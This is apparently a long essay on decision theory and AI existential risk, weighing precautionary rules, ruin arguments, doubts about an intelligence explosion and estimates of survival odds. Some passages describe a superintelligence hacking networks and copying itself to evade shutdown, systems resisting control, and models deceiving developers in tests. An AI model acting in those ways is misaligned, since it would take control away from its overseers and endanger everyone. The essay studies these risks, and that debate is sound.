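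A different problem with cheap precautions is that they might not work. Humanity might pay for the research and die out anyway, which is slightly worse than dying out without having paid. Strict maximin therefore favors spending nothing. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake has the same structure. Adding iron acetate to the lake would harm animals that drink from it, a loss of 5. The treatment might save the lake, it might be unnecessary, or it might fail, so that people lose the lake (12) as well as the 5. Under maximin, they leave the lake alone because the worst result of treating it (−17) is worse than the worst result of doing nothing (−12). Under minimax regret, they treat it because their regret would be at most 5 if they treated the lake needlessly or in vain, but 7 if they did nothing and treatment would have saved it.

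Without probabilities, minimax regret justifies safety research better than maximin does. Maximin is better suited to justifying a worldwide halt, which would come closer to guaranteeing safety if every country kept to it, but a halt also gives up larger gains than safety research does. It is hard to find a precaution against superintelligence that is certain to work and sacrifices little.

Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic excludes invented dangers, but it also reintroduces a judgment about likelihood. The encyclopedia also describes the view of the philosopher David Resnik, who calls a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as arguments from coherence, analogy or explanatory power. He accepts that a plausible threat can be extremely unlikely. Good's intelligence explosion might qualify, since it at least has a stated mechanism. Still, a person who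 takes superintelligence seriously and dismisses an alien invasion presumably thinks the first is more likely.

Steel objects more generally that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that several rules that usually conflict would agree on it, so people learn little about what to do when the conditions fail. Sunstein similarly argues that everybody would take a precaution that was nearly free and certain to prevent a catastrophe, but that real policies involve hard trade-offs. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and argues that a varied set of practices from navigation matches people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does.

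*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers another defense of precaution, based on avoiding risk rather than on aversion to unknown odds. It allows for versions of the principle that give the worst case extra weight without making it decisive. Someone who reasons this way might still refuse a gamble after learning its exact odds. But if the worst case isn't decisive, they have to decide how much weight to give it, and the odds may matter again.

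### Ruin and repeated bets

Expected loss is a good guide to what an insurance company should charge for fire cover, because the company insures thousands of houses and its losses average out. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that this reasoning fails for ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. For example, a gambler who has lost everything can't keep playing to win it back.

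Taleb and his co-authors make the point with probability theory. Suppose that each of a series of ventures carries a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying humanity. Any one of them might look reasonable, but after about 7,000, humanity is as likely as not to have been destroyed, and after 50,000 its chance of having survived is less than 1%. The argument that justified the first venture would justify each of the others. They conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable" and rule out actions that carry one.

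Taleb and his co-authors apply the precautionary principle only to harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. An accident at a nuclear power plant can be terrible, but its effects are mostly local and well studied, so they would use cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which spread uncontrollably and cross-breed with wild plants. Advanced AI looks more like the crops than the power plant by this test, since people can copy software around the world in minutes. Readers who think the crops have turned out to be safe may suspect that the test is too broad. Taleb and his co-authors would answer that a good record so far cannot rule out ruin, because by the time there is evidence of ruin, it is too late to prevent it.

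They also reply to people who distrust all forecasts of catastrophe. Doubt about a model widens the range of possible outcomes in both directions, and a greater chance of a good outcome does not make up for a greater chance of ruin. They conclude that skeptics about climate models should support more precaution. Similarly, someone who thinks nobody can predict what superintelligence would do has a reason to be more careful with it.

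However, repeated bets make ruin practically certain only if they go on indefinitely and the risk does not shrink fast enough. If the first venture has a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds two in 10,000. The risk from successive AI systems might fall as people learn to control them, or rise as the systems become more capable, and probability theory cannot settle which.

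Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because its harm lasts for all future time, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But humanity would probably not have lasted forever, so the loss is probably enormous but finite. Treating it as infinite also makes choices impossible. If holding back from AI leaves even a slightly greater chance that a pandemic destroys humanity, holding back has an infinite expected loss too. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this by treating ordinary natural variation as having practically no chance of causing ruin, since life on Earth has survived it for three billion years. That record does not cover nuclear war or engineered diseases.

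### When both choices could end in disaster

The difficulty appears in the earlier example if we add another disaster that only AI could avert. Suppose that in this case proceeding yields 100 and holding back yields −1000.

| | AI proves harmless | AI proves catastrophic | Only AI averts another disaster | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 | 100 | 1000 |
| Hold back | 20 | 0 | −1000 | 1100 |

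Both acts now have a worst outcome of −1000, so maximin produces a tie. People sometimes break such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, which favors proceeding, by 100 to 0. Minimax regret also favors proceeding, because people who hold back when only AI could have saved them end up 1100 worse off than if they had proceeded.

A small change in an invented number can reverse the decision, and so can adding or removing a column. If the other disaster were slightly milder, at −950 instead of −1000, maximin would again favor holding back, while minimax regret would still favor proceeding. At −900 the two largest regrets would be equal. Someone using expected utility could give an unlikely column little weight, but under maximin and minimax regret it counts as much as any other.

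Sunstein's main objection to the strong form is that it forbids every option. He takes it to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation expensive. But regulation carries possible risks too, so the strong form forbids both regulating and not regulating. A version by the philosopher Martin Peterson shows how this happens. His rule excludes any act with a non-zero chance of an outcome below some floor. With a floor of −500, the rule excludes only proceeding if people consider the first two columns of the table, but it excludes both acts if they consider all three.

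Sunstein thinks people overlook the problem because they tend to fixate on one danger at a time. According to Ethics Unwrapped, he also suspects they feel the losses from a new technology more than the benefits they give up by restricting it, and that they trust whatever seems natural.

Defenders reply that Sunstein attacks a version hardly anyone holds. Most versions apply only to severe dangers, and many require some evidence that the danger is plausible. If nobody has good evidence for the third column, people can leave it out, and both rules again favor holding back. But Steel points out that a plausibility threshold is not enough, because a harm caused by the precaution may also meet it. For example, a serious pandemic that AI could help stop is plausible.

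Steel himself replies that a precaution must be proportionate to the threat, and he defines proportionality by two requirements. The first, consistency, is that a standard of evidence that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. The second, efficiency, is that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test. He applies the first requirement to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the precautionary principle can consistently recommend a preemptive war in those circumstances, nobody can use the principle to justify one.

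People choose a version by setting a safety target and then finding the lowest standard of evidence that leads to consistent recommendations. In the table, bare possibility is too low a standard because it rules out both acts. Suppose the standard is higher and requires a mechanism that scientists have described in some detail. If the evidence that AI could be catastrophic meets this standard, and the evidence that only AI could avert another disaster does not, the principle supports holding back. If mandatory testing would meet the safety target as well as a ban would, and cost less, the efficiency requirement favors testing.

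Steel's version avoids Sunstein's charge without using a numerical probability. But people still have to judge which of two dangers has better evidence behind it, and they may disagree about that as much as they do about probabilities.

There is also a formal objection from Peterson, who claimed to prove that every serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. The economist Alan Randall replied that the proof assumes people can list every outcome and judge its relative likelihood, but the principle is meant for situations where they can't. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) extends Peterson's results to deep uncertainty and to values that people cannot measure on a common scale, which weakens Randall's reply.

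### Surprises that nobody has listed

Maximin and minimax regret require a complete list of possible outcomes. With a new technology, the worst outcome may be one that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, propose a way to include such outcomes and state when including them favors the safe option.

In standard decision theory, a state of the world is either on the list of possibilities or off it. Dominitz and Manski instead give each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how far a person counts it as a possibility. These degrees are not probabilities and need not add up to one. To apply minimax regret, the person multiplies the regret in each state by its degree of membership. In the table above, suppose the first two columns have full membership and the third has a membership of 0.5. The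 largest regret from holding back falls from 1100 to 550, below the 1000 from proceeding. Minimax regret favors proceeding only if the third column's membership is above about 0.91.

Maximin does not work well with this method. One of the paper's tests is that a state with zero membership should not affect the choice. But if every real outcome has a positive value, an excluded state gets a weighted value of zero, which is lower than all of them, so every act has the same worst value and they all tie.

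To account for surprises, Dominitz and Manski add a catch-all state that stands for everything nobody has listed. Nobody knows what each act would yield in it, but people may be able to set limits on how much better one act would do than the other. Suppose the only listed state is the one in which AI proves harmless, where proceeding is better by 80. Suppose the catch-all state has a membership of 0.2, and that in a surprise people would be between 100 and 1000 better off for having held back. After weighting, the advantage of holding back is between 20 and 200. The 80 falls inside this range, so adding up the weighted results gives no definite answer. If a surprise favored holding back by at least 400, the weighted advantage would be at least 80 and holding back would be at least as good. Minimax regret gives a definite answer even with the original range. The largest weighted regret is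 200 for proceeding and 80 for holding back, so under this rule people should hold back.

These results depend on the assumption that surprises mostly hurt people who proceed. Dominitz and Manski take the idea from earlier work by Grant and Quiggin and apply it to global warming, which may turn out worse than every current model predicts. In their example, rapid cuts in emissions might be the safe option, while gradual cuts are open to bad surprises. The assumption is more contested for AI, since holding back could also lead to bad surprises. If a surprise could favor either act by as much as 1000, the largest weighted regret is 200 for both, and minimax regret no longer favors caution.

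It is also unclear where a membership of 0.2 would come from. Dominitz and Manski chose a neutral term because they found no agreed meaning for words such as "credible" or "realistic", and they plan to ask real decision-makers for their numbers. Until then, someone who cannot give a probability for superintelligence may find it just as hard to give a degree of membership.

### A little more risk each time

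Even a consistent version of the principle might never apply to AI, because each new system adds so little risk. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, makes this objection in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025). She draws on Thoma's work in *Time for caution* (2022) on risks that become serious only when many choices are taken together.

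Suppose the principle forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and each new AI system adds a 1 in 10,000 chance. No single system comes near the limit, but the total risk is almost 1% after a hundred systems and almost 2% after two hundred. There is also no obvious place to stop, because the limit is likely to be vague and one more system never seems to make the difference.

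Vredenburgh thinks many risks from AI have this form. She compares some of them with a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so the system appeared sound until too many banks were short at once. AI systems that gradually spread through government, business and the armed forces could make those institutions fragile in a similar way, without any single decision causing it.

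The principle does not specify whether people should judge one choice or the whole series. Vredenburgh argues that if they judge a single system, the principle will probably require them to build it, since the added risk is tiny and the benefits may be large. If they judge the whole series, it would probably recommend caution. She expects politicians to take the short view, given how they have handled climate change.

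Taleb and his co-authors start from the same arithmetic and avoid the problem by refusing the first small risk. But always judging a risk by the longest series it could belong to would rule out a great many technologies. It is more practical to decide about the whole series at once. A legislature can limit the total risk or require a license for every system above a certain size, much as fishery regulators set a quota for the season instead of judging each boat's catch. This gives the precautionary principle a definite scope, although legislators still have to agree on what that scope is.

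### A ban until safety is shown

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a decision of this kind. It supports a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the statement in October 2025. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

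The first condition is a strong form of the precautionary principle. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, and it requires a broad consensus, which is more than most regulators demand for a drug or a power plant. The second condition resembles the Wingspread Conference's demand for an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be affected. A technology could meet the first condition and fail the second if most people did not want it.

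The statement gives no probability of catastrophe. It also distinguishes superintelligence from AI tools that could improve health and prosperity, which the ban would not cover. This makes Gardiner's condition about gains easier to meet, because people give up less by forgoing superintelligence if narrower systems can deliver most of the medical and economic benefits. It is unclear how much less they would give up, and at what point a series of ever more capable tools becomes superintelligence, so Vredenburgh's problem could return at the boundary of the ban.

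It is also hard to see how developers could meet the burden of proof, because they would have to show that a system was safe before it existed. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tested a method for checking whether decision-makers understand an AI system well enough to approve it. They note that people can sometimes measure a system directly when uncertainty is low, but may have to rely on structural and theoretical arguments when it is very high. Scientists are less likely to agree on such arguments than on test results. Supporters of the ban can reply that this is a good reason not to build the system yet.

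One of the cases in that study came from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They also want a worldwide halt, but their reason is that they think human extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. They don't need maximin or a principle for unknown odds. With a 90% chance of catastrophe and the payoffs in the first two columns of the table, the expected value is −890 for proceeding and 2 for holding back.

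People easily confuse the two arguments because they support similar policies, but they are open to different objections. Evidence that the chance of extinction was only 1% would refute Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast, while a supporter of the precautionary principle could accept it and still favor a ban. Sunstein's objection is a problem for anyone who would ban a technology because of a mere possibility, but it has little force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who think one of the two dangers is far more likely than the other.

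## The view that giving the risk little attention is reasonable

A person can accept the rule of expected loss, agree that human extinction would be an immense loss, and still spend almost no time or money on the risk from superintelligence. Some who take this view see no good reason to expect machines to become that powerful. Others expect AI to spread slowly enough for ordinary safeguards to keep up, or think that the harm AI already does deserves more of the limited attention of lawmakers and researchers.

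### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then quickly go far beyond it. The hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are, in Chalmers's comparison, as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. At a constant 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. Because growth at a constant rate is this slow, proponents usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and intelligence approaches infinity at a specific date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

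Thorstad points out that growth of this kind tends not to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations forecast Thorstad cites has it leveling off at about 11 billion by 2100. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to explain why the growth would continue through many more doublings.

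One reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Similarly, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years only because the industry devoted vastly more money and labor to research.

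Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks could slow AI self-improvement. An AI system might write the code for its successor in minutes and still have to wait for new chips or the results of a long experiment. If a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster, even if the rest takes almost no time.

More computing power may not bring proportionally more intelligence, either. A doubling every two years multiplies capacity by about 33 million over fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that machines became 33 million times as intelligent. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online summary of the paper, Thorstad uses this point against Bostrom's assumption that machines become easier to improve as they get better. If each gain in hardware has added less intelligence than the last, machines have been getting harder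 to improve. This is difficult to check because there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is implausible before we look at the evidence, and that people should give it little credence until someone produces evidence strong enough to overcome that implausibility. He doesn't claim to have shown that an explosion is impossible.

In a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, the philosopher Luciano Floridi compared belief in the singularity to a religious faith. He wrote that true AI is logically possible but utterly implausible, because nobody has any idea how to begin building it. He objected especially to the word "could" in warnings about superintelligence, arguing that a rich relative you have never heard of could leave you a fortune, but you would be foolish to plan for it.

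His charge has held up less well than Thorstad's argument. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) also consider extinction by AI extremely unlikely, but they wrote in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* that AI models arguably had some form of intelligence and understanding of the world. The comparison with the rich relative also overlooks that companies are trying to build more capable machines, while nobody is trying to make a rich relative appear.

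A better objection from skeptics is that the case for danger is often poorly argued. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support, including speculative growth models and calculations of tipping points. Some papers linked the loss of control to the moment a machine becomes sentient or self-aware, which outsiders could not easily observe. The review leaves out the books, blogs and unreviewed papers where much of the debate takes place, so it may miss better arguments. Showing that an argument for a danger is poor also removes only one reason to believe in the danger, and is not evidence that the danger is absent.

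### Catastrophe without an explosion

Better AI systems add to the supply of researchers, so the growing difficulty of finding good ideas is a reason to relax only if it outweighs the extra research those systems do. Suppose each doubling of AI capability doubles the amount of research the systems can do, but takes 50% more research than the doubling before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third 6.75, and any number of doublings would fit into four years unless the process met some physical limit. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months, the third 27, and the first ten take more than a century.

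*Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, uses a model of this kind to reply to the skeptics. The outcome depends on how many doublings of performance each doubling of research effort eventually brings. If AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates when this number is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. A post about the paper prompted a discussion of this number. For linear programming, a kind of software that solves planning problems, the 90% range was 0.82 to 2.42 after a reader spotted an error in the draft, so the data allow either result.

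The same reader questioned whether copies of an AI system count as additional researchers, since a software company staffed entirely by copies of one talented engineer would have all her blind spots. The post's author replied that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company that keeps hiring human engineers has to accept less talented ones. He thought doubling the copies would roughly double the research. The reader expected this to hold only for the first few copies.

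A catastrophe may not require an intelligence explosion. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes a future in which millions of AI systems, each about as intelligent as a person, control large parts of the economy and many weapons. Their competition with humans could end in destruction even if no single system were superintelligent. Thorstad's argument is a good reason to doubt a forecast of infinite intelligence in 18 months, but it has little bearing on this scenario.

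### AI as an ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because a new method has to become a useful product and people then have to reorganize their work around it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took about forty years. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, for example, used a sepsis-prediction program that turned out to miss two-thirds of cases, and experiences like this make institutions careful.

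Narayanan and Kapoor think people have many ways to control a capable AI system even if its goals are not perfectly safe. People can limit its access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other machines. Narayanan and Kapoor would make society better able to absorb harm and recover from it, rather than restrict AI to a few licensed companies. For instance, if criminals use AI to write convincing scam emails, defenders can improve email filters. They think estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, and prefer measures that would be useful whatever the probability is.

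Other skeptics argue that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous machine. Steven Pinker's advice is not to build a computer that could destroy humanity. Richards and his co-authors point out that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and buildings. A superintelligent system could do without humans only after somebody had automated mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories, and each step would give people a chance to reconsider. Governments could also refuse to give the system control of weapons.

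Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine this argument in detail in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They see little hope of stopping a superintelligence once it exists. By definition it would be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, so it could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, or store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risk, while Agüera y Arcas works at Google, which develops AI.

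They find it more promising to stop before building such a machine, but that requires people to recognize the danger and cooperate. AI systems have developed abilities that their makers did not predict, and companies under competitive pressure have a reason to play down the risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading developers joined it. Someone also has to be watching for a chance to stop, so the argument that people will have such chances is a poor reason for giving the risk little attention.

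Swoboda and his co-authors also reconstruct an argument from human frailty, according to which AI becomes dangerous only through human carelessness, bad judgment or malice. Reducing these familiar failings would therefore also reduce the risk of extinction, without any special work on superintelligence. They accept that this could reduce many serious risks. But if every bad decision about AI counts as human frailty, the argument becomes trivial, and people still have to work out which decisions would lead to disaster, which may require studying the extreme scenarios.

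Resilience is less useful against a disaster that leaves nobody to recover. People made aircraft and electrical wiring safer by learning from accidents, but Swoboda and his co-authors think humanity would probably get only one chance with a hostile superintelligence. The comparison with electricity is also weakest inside AI companies. A hospital may wait years before it trusts a new program, while an AI company can use its latest system for its own research the day the system is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger against the fear that AI will suddenly take over hospitals and power grids than the fear that it will suddenly speed up AI research.

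They still recommend monitoring AI systems, limiting their access and strengthening society's defenses, all of which cost money. Their view supports spending that money on general protection rather than on superintelligence in particular, but some of the same projects would be funded either way.

### Attention and present harms

In June 2023, an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. As Swoboda and his co-authors summarize it, the editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another, which benefits technology companies, and that it lets a small group of executives dominate the debate about regulation.

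Richards and his co-authors made the fullest version of this case a month later in the magazine Noema. They wrote that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. The present dangers they listed included mass surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and military misuse. Measures against extinction could make some of these problems worse. For example, a law against publishing the code of powerful models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also protect monopolies and make AI companies less transparent.

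They denied that extinction by AI should rank with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as a global priority. But they supported some research on it, especially research that would also be useful soon, such as work on detecting manipulation by AI systems. This position is consistent with a small research budget like the one Shulman and Thornley proposed.

They also compared AI with asteroids, a known threat to humanity on which governments spend relatively little because a large impact is unlikely. But by Chevalier's generous count, the United States has spent billions of dollars to reduce that very small risk. Someone who thinks AI is at least as dangerous as asteroids could use the comparison to argue for spending more.

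In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), Price and Connelly replied to the editorial. Both have led the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once, but they mainly objected that the editors had not considered how bad the consequences would be if they were wrong. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one patient with a serious heart problem could be fatal.

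Price and Connelly use the space shuttle Challenger to show how institutions fail at this. The night before the launch in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers consulted by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about one in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly suggest a much stricter limit. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and they regard this rate as a crude upper bound on an acceptable risk to the whole species. They argue that no one had shown that AI met this standard, least of all a journal's editors deciding in private.

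This is a good objection to dismissing the risk, but it does not establish how much attention the risk should get. Emergency rooms can accept many false alarms because a blood test is cheap. Price and Connelly also mention criminal courts, which let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. A false alarm about AI would do little harm if it led to a research program but great harm if it led to a permanent ban. The challenge to Nature therefore works best as a defense of precautions that would do little harm if the alarm were false, and the editors could still have argued that other problems deserved more space.

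### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Researchers can test the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and his co-authors break it down into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, more influence for executives, a corporate focus on future risks, and laws aimed at future systems. For each, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction.

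Both sides cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made large companies liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis and his co-authors mention it as a sign that speculative fears were shaping policy, and report that critics thought such bills steered the American debate away from immediate problems. Swoboda and his co-authors reply that the governor vetoed it in 2024 and signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes. The fear of catastrophe did not prevail in that case, but nobody knows which other laws legislators might have written in the time they spent on the bill.

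In a 2025 paper in the journal PNAS, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how warnings about AI catastrophe affect individuals' concerns. They registered their plans in advance, then ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits, and then reported how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. All groups were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

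This is good evidence against the idea that one fear simply drives out another. But people answering a survey can worry about as many things as they like, while a parliament has time for only some of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly argues that the result counts against distraction in individuals but doesn't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Swoboda and his co-authors concede that some distraction is possible in these areas, though they find little evidence that it has been significant.

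### Four ways to survive

Skeptics usually ask how AI would destroy humanity, and find the answers speculative. Cappelen and his co-authors turn the question around and ask how humanity would survive. They consider four possibilities, which they call survival stories:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
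- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

Safety engineers know this as a Swiss cheese model. Every layer of protection has holes, and an accident happens only if something gets through all of them. If t, c, a and o are the chances that the four stories succeed, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, then

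chance of destruction = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o).

With an even chance for each story, the chance of destruction is one-half multiplied by itself four times, or 6.25%. Cappelen and his co-authors also calculate the result for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
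| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They consider the strong optimist overconfident and conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5%. To get below 0.1%, someone equally confident in all four stories would have to give each one a chance of about 82%. That is hard to justify because the chance given to each story has to assume that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose a skeptic is 90% sure that Thorstad is right and that AI will level off. She is also 90% sure that people could control powerful AI, but mostly because she expects it to develop slowly. If Thorstad is wrong, she may have to lower the second figure to 50%. Her estimate of the chance of disaster, based on these two stories alone, would then be 5% instead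 of 1%.

Cappelen and his co-authors give reasons to doubt each story. They think a permanent technical plateau seems unlikely because companies have invested so much talent and money in AI. A ban would have to cover the whole world, although each country would gain by breaking it. Powerful systems might compete with people for resources or resist attempts to control them. Oversight would have to keep working, and new abilities could sometimes develop faster than the methods for controlling them. If such gaps created a risk of disaster of only 0.1% a year, the chance of disaster over a thousand years would be about 63%.

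The philosopher Rory Svarc defends alignment by pointing out that conflict need not lead to destruction, since countries often have opposing goals without wiping each other out. In their published replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say that countries deter one another because they have roughly comparable power, but that people might be unable to deter a superintelligence. They add that recent AI models have deceived their developers in tests.

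These figures depend heavily on the time period. Cappelen and his co-authors ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, while most cost-benefit calculations for AI cover a decade or two. A risk of 6.25% spread evenly over 3,000 years is about 0.02% a decade, too low to justify many of the budgets economists have discussed. The risk may well be concentrated in the coming decades, but the model does not show this, so a skeptic could accept the 6.25% and still think there is no hurry.

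The model also raises a more serious problem for neglecting the risk. Cappelen and his co-authors observe that a technical plateau requires very little of us, but each of the other stories requires somebody to act. Countries have to negotiate and enforce a ban, and researchers have to develop safe goals and reliable controls. A person who feels safe because people will control AI is counting on others to do that work. Neglect makes sense only if she expects a plateau, or thinks companies and governments will do enough without special attention to extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as an ordinary technology might suggest.

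Cappelen and his co-authors say their approach shifts the burden of proof to skeptics, who must explain how humanity will survive. Thorstad puts the burden on people who predict an intelligence explosion, and demands extraordinary evidence from them. That demand is reasonable when the claim is that intelligence will approach infinity within months, but less obviously so when the danger comes from large numbers of AI systems no more intelligent than people.

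### Problems with multiplying the chances

Grossi (2025) objects in *What are the odds?* that the four layers are not as separate as the model suggests. Closing borders and washing hands can each protect people from Covid-19 when the other fails. But people would probably use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and this kind of oversight would fail if the overseers were not aligned themselves. Grossi supposes that half of the methods of oversight depend on alignment, which lowers the chance that oversight works from 50% to 25% and raises the chance of destruction from 6.25% to 9.4%. If another part of oversight depends on a successful ban, the chance of destruction rises to 10.4%.

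Not everyone needs to make this correction. Cappelen and his co-authors define the 50% as the chance that oversight works after alignment has already failed. Someone who chose the number with that definition in mind has already accounted for the connection between the two layers, and lowering it again would count that connection twice. Grossi's example is a useful warning to anyone who puts 50% on each layer only because they have no idea what number to use.

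He also argues that trying one story can weaken another. After accidents at nuclear power plants, countries cut back on nuclear research, so they may have been slower to develop safer reactors. Similarly, an attempt to ban advanced AI might reduce funding for research on how to control it. If the ban then failed, people would have only outdated methods for controlling powerful systems. Assigning each layer a single chance of success leaves out this effect, because an attempt at one layer can change the chances of later ones.

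Unknown survival stories could lower the estimate instead. In Grossi's calculation, adding one story with an even chance of success lowers the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%, and adding four such stories lowers it to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many stories are missing or how they would affect one another, so he concludes that people probably cannot give a definite number for the risk, or even a range.

The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests, in a related objection, that the model gives only an upper bound on the risk. He thinks it neglects, for example, a story in which there are many superintelligent systems and the safe ones restrain the dangerous ones. Cappelen and his co-authors are willing to add this as a fifth story. Humans might survive with a share of the world's resources if the systems bargained, but they might not survive if the systems fought.

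They accept that the model in principle gives an upper bound on the risk, but doubt that it greatly overstates it. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels, and it would be strange if your friend stayed away for a reason not on the list. The comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is. You can list those reasons because you have seen many people miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilization survive superintelligence.

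Grossi's uncertainty is weaker support for the skeptic than it appears from the figure of 0.39%. A person who puts the risk below 0.1% is also estimating, and knows no more about the missing stories than someone who puts it at 6.25%.

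## The view that holding back is also a gamble

A person can think that superintelligence might well kill everyone and still want it built soon. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and slow the aging that kill most of them. If so, a year's delay would lead to many deaths that could have been prevented, and anyone who proposes a delay has to show that it would reduce the risk from AI by enough to outweigh them.

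In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works through this argument in detail. His earlier papers on existential risk stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but this working paper counts only people now alive. He finds that they should often accept a high risk of extinction.

### A patient who is already dying

Writers who oppose the race to superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks risky surgery is a better comparison. A patient with severe heart disease might live for several more months without a bypass, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. Unlike someone who can stay safe by refusing to play Russian roulette, this patient is in danger whatever he does. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that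 everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

The comparison is imperfect, because a patient can consent to an operation, and his family will survive him if it fails.

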